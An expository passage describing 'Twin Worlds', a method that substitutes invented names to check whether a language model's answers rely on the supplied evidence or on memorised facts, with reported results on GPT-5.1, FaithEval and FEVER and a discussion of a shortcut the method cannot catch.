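*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's answers without training it, so it can't teach the model what inputs with evidence removed look like. The model first answers normally, then answers three more times, each time with different invented names replacing those in the question and evidence. The system translates the new answers back into the original names and abstains if fewer than two of the three match the first answer.

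In one example, a model is asked which position Gareth Bale played in his final season. The text states only that he spent much of his career as a winger, and the model answers "winger". When an invented name replaces Bale's, the model gives that answer once and otherwise replies that there is no information, so the system abstains.

When invented names replaced the real ones, GPT-5.1's translated answers matched the original 80% of the time if the passage supported the answer and 22% if it only mentioned the right names. With other real names as replacements, the figures were 69% and 48%. This supports the idea that familiar names prompt a model to answer from memory. However, roughly one in five supported answers also failed to match when the names were invented, so unfamiliar names may sometimes disrupt a model that uses the evidence.

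On FaithEval, a benchmark of questions that can't be answered from the supplied texts, GPT-5.1's abstention rate rose from 5% to 70%. On FEVER, F1 rose modestly, from 0.697 to 0.722. Nguyen and colleagues also selected 200 unanswerable questions on which two rival methods favoured answering. Their system abstained on 71% of these. The two rivals used for the selection had the lowest rates, down to 9%, but the comparison is unfair to them because of how the questions were selected. The other four methods, which abstained on 18% to 31%, make a fairer comparison, although the questions were chosen to look answerable.

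Invented names would help with the Colombiana claim if the model's answer relies on memorized facts about the film. With the year deleted and a made-up title, the model has no release date to recall, so it should stop answering REFUTES and the system would abstain. But a model that refutes every claim that contains an exact calendar date would answer REFUTES under any title. All three answers would match the first, and the system would accept the verdict. Twin Worlds can therefore detect answers that depend on memories of particular names, but not shortcuts that work equally well with invented ones.
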